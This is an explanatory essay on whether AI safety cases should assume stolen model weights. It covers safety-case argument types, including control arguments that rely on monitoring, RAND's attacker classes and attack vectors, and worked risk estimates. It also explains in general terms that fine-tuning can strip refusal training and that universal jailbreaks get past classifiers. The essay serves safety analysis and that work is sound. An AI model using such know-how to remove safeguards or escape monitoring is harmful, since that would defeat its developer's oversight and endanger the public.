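# Should safety cases assume that model weights will eventually be stolen?

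## Model weights, safety cases and security levels

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. Many of the safeguards that an AI safety case relies on work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it elsewhere without most of those safeguards.

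Anyone who writes a safety case for an AI model has to decide how to treat weight theft (also called exfiltration), the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control. A developer can take theft as the base case, meaning that it expects theft to happen and the safety argument must still hold. It can also give theft a probability and weigh it with other risks, or rely on security to rule it out. Some people doubt that a theft would add much harm. The decision matters most when choosing between refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves the ability in the weights, and capability limits, which keep the dangerous ability out of the weights.

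### What a copy of the weights contains

A language model is a very large set of simple calculations and the numbers used in them. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Those numbers hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in files.

The main study of how to protect model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It explains that weights are attractive to thieves largely because training a model costs far more than running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's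 architecture, the plan of how the calculations fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might be able to infer it from them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that a stolen weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples to change how it behaves. Because the developer still has its own copy, there is no missing file to reveal the theft.

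A developer can shut down its own servers but cannot delete a copy of the weights on someone else's disk, and whoever holds that copy can make more. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These were leaks rather than thefts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft up to December 2025.

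### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a main claim, for instance that a reactor is acceptably safe to operate at a certain site. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence such as test results or expert judgement supports the narrowest claims. An argument explains why each claim or piece of evidence supports the claim above it. The paper takes a safety engineering perspective and criticises writers of AI safety cases for sometimes skipping the argument and attaching evidence directly to a claim.

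Under one definition, a safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It therefore always includes assumptions about who will use the system, under what supervision, and how it can be stopped. A stolen model runs in an environment that the developer did not choose and probably did not describe.

The most influential account of safety cases for AI is *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). Under its approach, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period that the case covers, is below some threshold, such as 0.1 percent. The developer first describes the system and the decision, then lists the unacceptable outcomes, then justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then breaks the system into parts and estimates the risk from each part alone and from the parts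 acting together. The security of the weights is one of the assumptions about the setting, so the developer addresses it before estimating these risks.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer can make into four types. One is the inability argument, which holds that the AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it for anyone to download. They compare this to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. To support the argument, a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) works out how someone might use the model to cause harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any model able to help in one of those ways could also do, and trains the model on them. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. One proxy task in the paper is to correctly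 answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons development.

In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm if left alone but that monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it, just as jail stops a robber who could otherwise steal the diamond. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model behaves as intended even when it has the opportunity not to, like a robber who is free and able to steal the diamond but firmly law-abiding. Refusal training belongs here when the developer argues that the model will decline harmful requests however users phrase them. In the last type, deference, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers, which is like hiring a security firm and taking its manager's word that the diamond is safe. In 2024, AI advisers were far from credible enough for this.

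### An assumption that carries the argument

These types of argument differ greatly in how secure they need the weights to be. Clymer and colleagues list the same prerequisite for control and trustworthiness arguments: "AI system weights are secured." For control, their reason is that irresponsible actors who obtained the weights could run the model without the control measures. They don't list this prerequisite for deference arguments, but the advisers' credibility rests on a trustworthiness argument, so deference also requires secure weights.

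An inability argument depends least on the weights staying secure, because the developer has already assumed that anyone may have them. It still depends on this somewhat, because a model can become more dangerous after release, through further training or better "scaffolding", the software that people build around a model to extend its abilities. One remedy in the paper is for the developer to monitor the model and withdraw it if necessary, but the paper notes that this works only if the weights are secure. An inability argument will therefore hold after a theft only if there is a wide margin between what the model can do now and what would be dangerous.

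That margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on trustworthiness. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities. Developers will therefore have to give up inability arguments first, although these are the only type designed to hold after a theft.

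The paper's worked example explicitly includes the claim that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems, and it suggests testing this by having independent auditors attack the developer's security. The paper also proposes that developers give each claim a probability and combine them with the usual rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). A set of claims that must all hold can therefore never be more probable than the least probable of them. If a developer gives the claim about theft a probability of 95 percent, the chance that all the claims hold is at most 95 percent, however well the model does in testing. To support a case built around a risk of 0.1 percent, the developer would also have to show what happens in the other 5 percent.

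In practice the assumption can be much harder to spot. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete case for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, this assistant would give novices real uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm compared with the tools they already had. The paper defines novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Because of this uplift, the developer cannot use an inability argument, and the case depends entirely on the safeguards. A red team measures how long it takes to get around them, and the developer uses the result to estimate risk.

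The central equation is short. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of success after spending time t with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) the same chance with the safeguards on. A novice who needs answers to r harmful requests, and can use Q of them per day, spends r/Q days on the project. Getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and the benefit comes from people who give up in the meantime. The protective effect depends entirely on E(r). If someone has a stolen copy whose safeguards another person has already removed, E(r) is zero and the two curves are identical.

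Eleven sub-claims in this example support the proposition that the risk stays low *if* the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. The evidence that the safeguards will remain in place consists of the developer's own procedures and one sentence saying that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Theft of the weights is one way to remove the safeguards, and that sentence is the only evidence that theft is unlikely.

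The paper covers safeguards on an assistant that the developer hosts, and leaves published weights out of scope. The novice it considers could hardly break into a leading AI company, but would not have to if a more capable thief posted the weights online. The paper also simulates a sudden collapse of the safeguards, in which somebody discovers one trick that defeats them for every request. With its example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month, in the extreme case by restricting access to the assistant. That fallback would not work after a theft, because the developer cannot restrict access to stolen copies.

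### Where a safeguard lives

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues divide safeguards into those that gate a dangerous ability, by keeping users from reaching it, and those that shape the model so that it lacks the ability. When the concern is theft, the gating safeguards must be divided again, because some run on the developer's computers and others are built into the weights.

| Where the safeguard lives | Examples | What a thief receives |
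|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Identity checks, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account bans | Nothing of the safeguard; the model runs unmonitored |
| In the weights, as behaviour | Refusal training | The safeguard and the dangerous ability together, with the means to remove the safeguard |
| In the weights, as missing ability | Filtering of training data, removal of knowledge after training | A model without the ability, unless someone trains it back in |

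Most of the protection in the example just described comes from server-side safeguards. Of its six measures, only refusal training depends entirely on the weights. Another depends partly on them, because the developer retrains both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly found tricks. A stolen copy would keep the fixes made before the theft but miss all later ones. A thief might also take the classifiers, since they are models too, but would have no reason to run them.

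Refusal training stays in the weights when they are stolen, but a thief can remove it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that relatively few fine-tuning examples are enough to remove such safeguards while the model keeps its full capabilities, and that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates deployment mitigations, which make misuse of a running system less likely, from security mitigations, which make theft of the weights less likely. One reason it gives for security mitigations is that they stop an attacker from removing deployment mitigations such as refusal training.

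The third row of the table does not fit neatly into the four types of argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues class "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, as a control measure, alongside monitoring and isolation. The 2025 example groups it with the filtering of training data. The second grouping is more useful for considering theft, because stolen weights would still lack the removed knowledge but would no longer be monitored. However, current unlearning methods are fragile, so the knowledge may not stay removed.

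Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that stolen weights would pose similar risks, but potentially without any of the mitigations. Closed models are also more capable on average than open-weight ones, and a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that encourage a company to be careful.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

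Whether a developer can prevent the theft of model weights depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their judgements to divide attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably withstand most attacks of that class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

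| Level | Attacker's approximate resources | Example of an attacker | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 (against OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 (against OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
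| SL3 (against OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 (against OC4) | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 (against OC5) | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | A leading cyber power on one of its top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

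The wording of the definitions grows more cautious towards the top. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, whereas for an SL5 system one "could plausibly" claim that it thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. The step from SL3 to SL4 is also larger than the numbering suggests, since the leading states can each mount more than a hundred operations of the OC4 class in a year. RAND's suggested number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. (The 2026 study renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to make room for a parallel scale for research ideas. The definitions are the same.)

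RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system altogether, for example by finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps; physical access, ranging from tampered devices to a military takeover of the building; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

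RAND included an attack vector only if there was evidence of real use, several experts testified that it had been used, or most of those who commented thought it was new but likely. The categories of vector are largely separate routes to the weights, so heavy spending on software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. The experts thought eight of the 38 vectors were unlikely to succeed for anyone below OC4 but feasible for states, so a company preparing only for criminals could reasonably ignore those eight.

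The security level scale is rough. Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top two levels. Their views ranged from the opinion that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the opinion that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A safety case that cites a security level as evidence is also subject to this disagreement.

### Theft by whom, when, and of what

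In these terms, the question is whether a developer's safety case must still hold after a particular class of attacker obtains a copy of a particular model within a particular period. A yes or no answer means little until the model, the class of attacker and the period are specified.

The attacker's identity affects both the chance that a theft succeeds and what happens to the stolen copy. An intelligence service that wants a model for its own use has reason to keep it private. An insider with a grievance may put it on the internet, where the novices in the 2025 example can find it. A safety case about misuse by novices could therefore remain valid after some thefts but not others.

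The literature on AI safety cases differs from the older engineering tradition on how long a case should cover. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues tie a case to its deployment window. Feakins and colleagues object that a proper safety case covers a system's whole life, from early design to decommissioning. Theft extends the period further, because a stolen copy keeps working after the developer has retired the original. A longer period also makes theft more likely, because it leaves time for more attempts. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely. If each attempt independently had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 64 percent.

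Theft is most concerning while a model is well ahead of anything people can download legally. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose, falls as open-weight models catch up. The risk also depends on which version is stolen. The developer in the 2025 example compares its safeguarded assistant with a "helpful-only" one, trained to answer every request. A company that keeps such a version for testing has a second set of weights with the dangerous abilities, and a thief who took it would have no refusal training to remove.

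## The case for assuming theft

The most demanding position is that a developer should write its safety case as if hostile people already had the weights. Four claims support it. The chance of theft grows with each year that the weights exist. A theft cannot be undone. The developer may never learn that one took place. The best-equipped attackers can overcome any AI company's present defences. If all four are true, a safety case that assumes the weights are secure will probably become invalid at some unpredictable time, and the developer will have no way to make that assumption true again.

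The yearly chances of theft accumulate because a theft is permanent. A developer can't cancel stolen weights as a bank cancels a stolen card, and fixing the weakness the thief used only prevents further thefts. The defences therefore have to hold in every year of a model's life. Even the policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* argues that companies can protect their most important weights, grants that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once.

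A safety case still looks sound after an unnoticed theft. The developer keeps citing secure weights and never starts its plan for responding to a theft. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that victims never detect most attacks by states. His evidence is that most of the targets in leaked records of the US National Security Agency never appear in public disclosures. This evidence is imperfect, since a victim may detect an attack without disclosing it. A theft may also be quick. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to detect such thefts, which aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

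*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 Financial Times story on the two companies' present defences. Security reviews put both at or just below SL3, which is enough against criminal groups but not against states. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

### A worked example

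The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that thieves have a 10 percent chance of taking a model's weights in any one year, and that the model matters for three years. The chance that the weights stay secure throughout is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance of theft is 27 percent. With a yearly probability p, the chance over n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

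Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent if no theft happens and 2 percent if one does. The total risk is then

(1 − P) × 0.1% + P × 2% = 0.073% + 0.542% = about 0.61%.

Theft accounts for 88 percent of that total. Halving the no-theft risk, for instance with better classifiers on the developer's servers, cuts the total by only 6 percent, while halving the after-theft risk cuts it by 44 percent. These percentages change if the yearly chance of theft is 1 percent.

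| | Theft chance 10% a year | Theft chance 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft over three years | 27% | 3.0% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 0.61% | 0.16% |
| Share of the total due to theft | 88% | 38% |
| Reduction from halving the no-theft risk | 6% | 31% |
| Reduction from halving the after-theft risk | 44% | 19% |

At the lower rate, the developer gains more from ordinary safeguards than from preparing for theft. The two terms are equal when the chance of theft over the whole period is 4.8 percent, or about 1.6 percent a year. Yet even at 1 percent a year, the total is more than 0.15 percent, which exceeds the 0.1 percent threshold that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues use as an example. A developer that left theft out of its calculation would wrongly report that it had met the threshold.

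In the example, improving refusal training lowers only the no-theft term if thieves can strip that training out. A capability limit that survives theft lowers both terms, and if it halves each one, it halves the total at any theft rate.

Some of the assumptions favour the argument. The formula assumes that the yearly chance of theft is known, constant and independent of what happened in other years. If a developer instead thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the average is still 10 percent but the three-year chance falls to 25 percent, because part of the uncertainty is about whether the defences work at all. The 2 percent after-theft risk matters much more. If it is 0.2 percent, with everything else as in the first column, the total falls to 0.13 percent and theft supplies 43 percent of it. Someone who believes that thieves could do little with a model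 that they cannot already do will set the after-theft risk close to the no-theft risk, and the argument loses most of its force. The example also uses a single after-theft figure for all thieves.

### How far its advocates go

Most people who expect theft conclude that developers need much better security, not that models must be safe even if stolen. The most detailed forecast is Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, when the leading US company has reached only the third security level for weights, and the US government finds out within a month. The remedy is tighter security, and the company then needs about a year of top-priority government help to get from the third level to the fifth. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and found a strong consensus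 that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. A scenario is not evidence that something will happen, and people who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than their colleagues do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a starker claim in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He says that a terrorist or rogue state with the weights could do as it liked, "circumventing any safety layers". A security expert told him that if China made theft its first priority, it could probably take the weights of a human-level AI system even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. Even a single-digit chance would be uncomfortable in the worked example, where a 4.8 percent chance of theft accounts for half of the risk. Aschenbrenner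 nevertheless rejects fatalism, arguing that American companies only have to stay ahead of the effort China actually makes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 commentary, also holds that protection from foreign states would take "a level of security never seen before".

Ladish goes slightly further on both points. In the 2024 talk, he said of states stealing weights and other crucial secrets, "I expect it has already happened". He also said that no developer can align a model in a way that prevents misuse by people who hold its weights. Together, these statements imply that a safety case built on refusal training was already unsound in 2024 for any model dangerous enough to matter. Ladish did not think the models of the time were that dangerous, and he called securing the weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety.

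*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) comes closest to the full position. It discusses models at ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's scale of dangerous capability, and concludes that a leak of one would be disastrous unless its safety training were virtually guaranteed never to fail, whatever methods attackers later invented. The safety training would have to hold permanently because a thief can keep the file and wait for better removal methods than those testers can try today. The paper uses this point to explain why Anthropic wants to prevent theft, but it does not go as far as saying that developers should not build such models.

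*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) states most plainly that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent". It argues that the files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to pass on without a trace, and it cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. This reasoning applies less well now. Brundage estimates that a trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, which makes it slower to smuggle out. Meta had also given LLaMA to outsiders, and a company that keeps its weights on its own servers runs a smaller risk.

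Among official documents, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes closest to assuming theft. It notes that safeguards developed for open-weight models "allow developers to plan for leaks" of closed ones, and gives the example of Llama 3.1, whose largest version reportedly leaked before Meta published it. But planning for a leak is a weaker requirement than showing that the model would be safe after one.

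*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 forum post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the argument most clearly, although it covers more than theft. It supposes that the leading company has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and that nobody can steal it. Other groups would probably still have AGI within a year. Anyone who expects this to go well must therefore argue either that it would be safe for many groups to have AGI or that something will stop them from getting it. A safety case must likewise show either that the model is safe in other hands or that it will not reach them.

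### Precedents in engineering

Engineers in several fields already assume that a protection will fail, even though they hope it will hold. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change. Modern cryptographers follow the principle and publish their algorithms.

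Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A model that met the same standard would be safe in anyone's hands, but a model has no equivalent of a key, because the weights are both the system and the secret. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but a thief who copies them unencrypted while the model is running gets all of its capabilities. An army can replace stolen keys, whereas a developer has no way to make stolen weights stop working. The principle therefore gives AI developers a goal but no method for reaching it. Of their safeguards, only limits on the model's capabilities come close to meeting it.

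A more recent precedent comes from network security. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on "zero trust" networks, advising organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside, which security staff call "assume breach". Under this guidance, organisations should check every request for data, wherever it comes from, and give each person and program as little access as possible. This is a good precedent for distrusting perimeter defences, but the internal checks are meant to keep an intruder away from valuable data, and assuming weight theft means assuming that those checks have failed too. Zero trust therefore supports layered security more than it supports planning for what happens after a theft.

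Nuclear licensing is the closest match. A design-basis accident is one that a plant's designers must assume will happen, and that the plant must withstand without endangering the public. In the standard American example, the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system breaks completely, and the emergency cooling must still keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Nobody expects that pipe to break during the life of the plant, but the designers must install emergency cooling even if they can show that the pipe is strong. By analogy, a developer with excellent security would still have to show what follows if it fails.

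The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest when the cause is deliberate. A thief looks for the point at which a developer is least prepared, so engineers cannot estimate the chance of theft from past failures as they can with pipes. A reactor also has a containment building, which lets engineers calculate how much radiation would reach the public, while nothing contains a stolen copy of the weights. The list of design-basis events has limits too. American rules do not require a plant to have design features specifically against attacks by an enemy state, because national defence is the government's job. A regulator that followed the nuclear model would name the thefts that a developer must plan for, and might leave the most capable thieves to the government.

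### A strong version and a conditional one

The strong version of the argument requires every safety case to hold even if the most dangerous plausible thief has the weights, however good the developer's security is. The conditional version requires a developer to assume theft by any attacker above its security level, but lets it rely on its security against the rest. A developer at SL3 would assume that a foreign intelligence service has the model, but not that a criminal gang does. The conditional version follows more directly from the four claims, because the fourth concerns only the best-equipped attackers.

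Developers already publish much of what they would need to apply the conditional version. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of software exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Under the conditional version, the safety case must cover any attacker the security team declares out of scope, because otherwise the developer has no argument about that attacker.

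The conditional version is weak because of what "above your security level" means. Dean makes RAND's levels more precise by defining each as a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. But a determined attacker can try again. If a system only just met this standard and faced one independent attempt every two months, it would face 18 attempts in three years, and the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. A developer that wants to rely on its security against some class of attacker therefore needs evidence covering the model's whole life, which a security level alone does not provide.

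A stolen copy may also spread beyond the first thief. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that the governments behind the strongest hacking operations would not want terrorists to have a very powerful model either, and would probably try to guard what they had taken. A safety case about misuse by novices could then remain valid after the theft, but only while the thief kept the copy secure, and the developer cannot inspect the thief's security.

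At present the two versions lead to similar conclusions. A company at or just below SL3 has to assume theft by states and by its more capable insiders, and a copy stolen by an insider may become public. The conclusions would differ much more for a company at SL4 or SL5.

### Whether the strong version would forbid most capable models

One objection to the strong version is that few of the most capable models could meet it. The model in the worked example fails because its risk after theft is 20 times the threshold. The developer could not fix this by limiting the model to its own staff, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model too. The strong version would therefore, in effect, restrict which models a company may train.

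However, developers have already put some capable models through a test of this kind. A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to hostile people along with everyone else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed the tamper resistance of its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. So at that time, a company could judge a model close to the frontier fit for anyone to hold. The case is weaker evidence of how many models would pass a strict rule. Other open-weight models had similar scores, so the release may have added little risk. But the best models on the test came within five points of the estimate for human experts, so a regulator who looked at absolute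 risk might have rejected all of the models.

A developer can also change a model that fails, for example by filtering dangerous knowledge out of its training data, provided a thief can't restore that knowledge with further training. This is harder when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A model that helps people find and repair software flaws can also help attackers find them. The objection is right about such models, and the strong version would forbid them.

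Whether that makes the rule too strict depends on the chance of theft. At 10 percent a year, the model in the example carries six times the permitted risk, so the threshold itself rules it out. If the developer halves the no-theft risk to 0.05 percent and improves its security, the model meets the threshold as long as the chance of theft over three years stays below about 2.6 percent, or 0.9 percent a year. The strong version would still forbid the model, and a company that gets no credit for better security has less reason to pay for it. Under the conditional version, each step up the security scale means the model must be safe in the hands of fewer potential thieves, provided the developer can show that its defences will last as long as the model stays dangerous.

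## The case for treating theft as one risk among several

A developer can also treat theft as one of several ways someone might misuse its model. The developer lists the routes to a serious harm, estimates how likely and damaging each one is, and argues that the total risk is acceptable. How much theft adds to that total depends on who could steal the weights and what they would do with them.

The fullest published example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. Theft matters most in the part on known chemical and biological weapons, which addresses the risk that individuals or small groups with few resources could use a model to obtain such weapons. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to this risk "very low but not negligible".

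### Two thefts in a list of eight threats

Anthropic gives its less capable models ASL-2 protections and its more capable models the stricter ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, vetting of customers who want an exemption, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and tighter security for the weights.

Anthropic describes eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon from its ASL-3 models. It thinks the most likely is a publicly known universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. An attacker might also find a jailbreak privately, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, or piece together help from the answers to innocent-looking questions. Variants 5 and 6 are thefts, and Anthropic has redacted the remaining one.

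In variant 5, the attacker steals the weights to get a private copy without safeguards. Anthropic considers this unlikely because most attackers would find the theft very difficult. In variant 6, someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected version widely available, and the attacker uses that version. Anthropic also considers this unlikely, because the thief would have to steal the weights and then spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down.

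The reasoning about variant 5 is fairly convincing for small groups with few resources. Such a group would have to be skilled enough to break into a leading AI company but not skilled enough to build a weapon unaided. Some criminal groups may fit that description, but probably not many. In variant 6, one party does the hacking and another has the intent, so no single group needs both.

The shutdown argument has some force. Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes, and a model that large needs expensive servers. Most novices would therefore depend on somebody else to host the stolen model, and the authorities could close such a service. Closing it helps only until another host appears, and may not help at all if the authorities need cooperation from a country that refuses. The developer must also notice the leak before anyone can act. Anthropic pays outside firms to search hidden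 parts of the internet for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. Its published description of that work does not mention copies of the weights, although the company has redacted some details.

Theft would also be worse than most of the other threats on the list. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly is of limited use. It had earlier estimated that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, and in February 2026 it knew of none in the previous six months. A stolen copy is available every day, and the developer cannot patch it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warned that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that the company's threat model is about. The February report gives no probability for either theft, so readers cannot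 check whether the low likelihood makes up for the greater harm.

### Models whose theft would matter little

Anthropic says that its ASL-2 models add little catastrophic risk because they could not help attackers much, "even if fully accessible to them". This inability argument still holds if someone steals the weights. The models also have refusal training, but the claim does not depend on it.

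Part of the evidence comes from a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards, similar to what a thief would have. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (the most capable ASL-2 model) scored 42 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 (an ASL-3 model) scored 63 percent. Anthropic also tested its models on two long virology tasks.

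| Test | Best ASL-2 result | Best ASL-3 result | Threshold for ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning score compared with internet only | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | 2.8 times |
| First virology task | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Second virology task | 0.635 | 0.912 | 0.8 |

The inability argument is plausible for the ASL-2 models because they stayed below every threshold, but on the first virology task the gap was only 0.04. A thief could also do more than remove the safeguards, for example by training the model further on biology.

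Anthropic cannot say the same of its stronger models. It defines ASL-3 protections as being for models that could give meaningful uplift to attackers with full access. The two tiers therefore differ roughly in whether the safety argument would still hold after a theft. In effect, Anthropic asks what would happen if hostile people had each model. If the answer is reassuring, it relies on the model's limits; otherwise, it relies on safeguards and on theft being unlikely.

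Those safeguards would do little after a theft. In its 2025 ASL-3 document, Anthropic requires testers to show that attackers with realistic access cannot consistently get dangerous help. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this test "may be difficult or impossible" to pass if the weights are public.

### The controls, and why theft may become more attractive

Anthropic's estimate that theft is unlikely depends on the company's security, and an appendix to the February report describes ten controls. Four make stolen passwords less useful: staff log in with physical keys, only approved company devices can reach systems that hold weights, users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if they come from an unapproved network. Four more limit what intruders can do or help detect them. Only approved software runs on staff devices, the company separates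 its more sensitive networks from the rest, automatic monitoring flags unusual activity, and technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to outside storage.

The ninth control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. The tenth caps how fast data can leave the secure environment, which turns the size of the model into a defence. A two-terabyte file takes about half an hour to copy at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which leaves far more time to notice the theft. (These speeds are illustrative, and Anthropic does not publish its limits.)

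Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, listed the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. It also gave three reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. The company is adding computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps capable attackers. Other ways of getting at a model's abilities are also closing.

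Threats are hard to estimate separately because safeguards against one can make another more likely. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic has been making this harder and has also tightened its checks on customers. According to rud.is's summary of the company's reasoning, each of these measures makes theft more attractive by comparison. Better server-side safeguards can therefore shift some risk to theft, and a developer that improves its classifiers should not assume that the chance of theft stays the same.

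### What "opportunistic theft" means, and how the standard has changed

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The security standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources.

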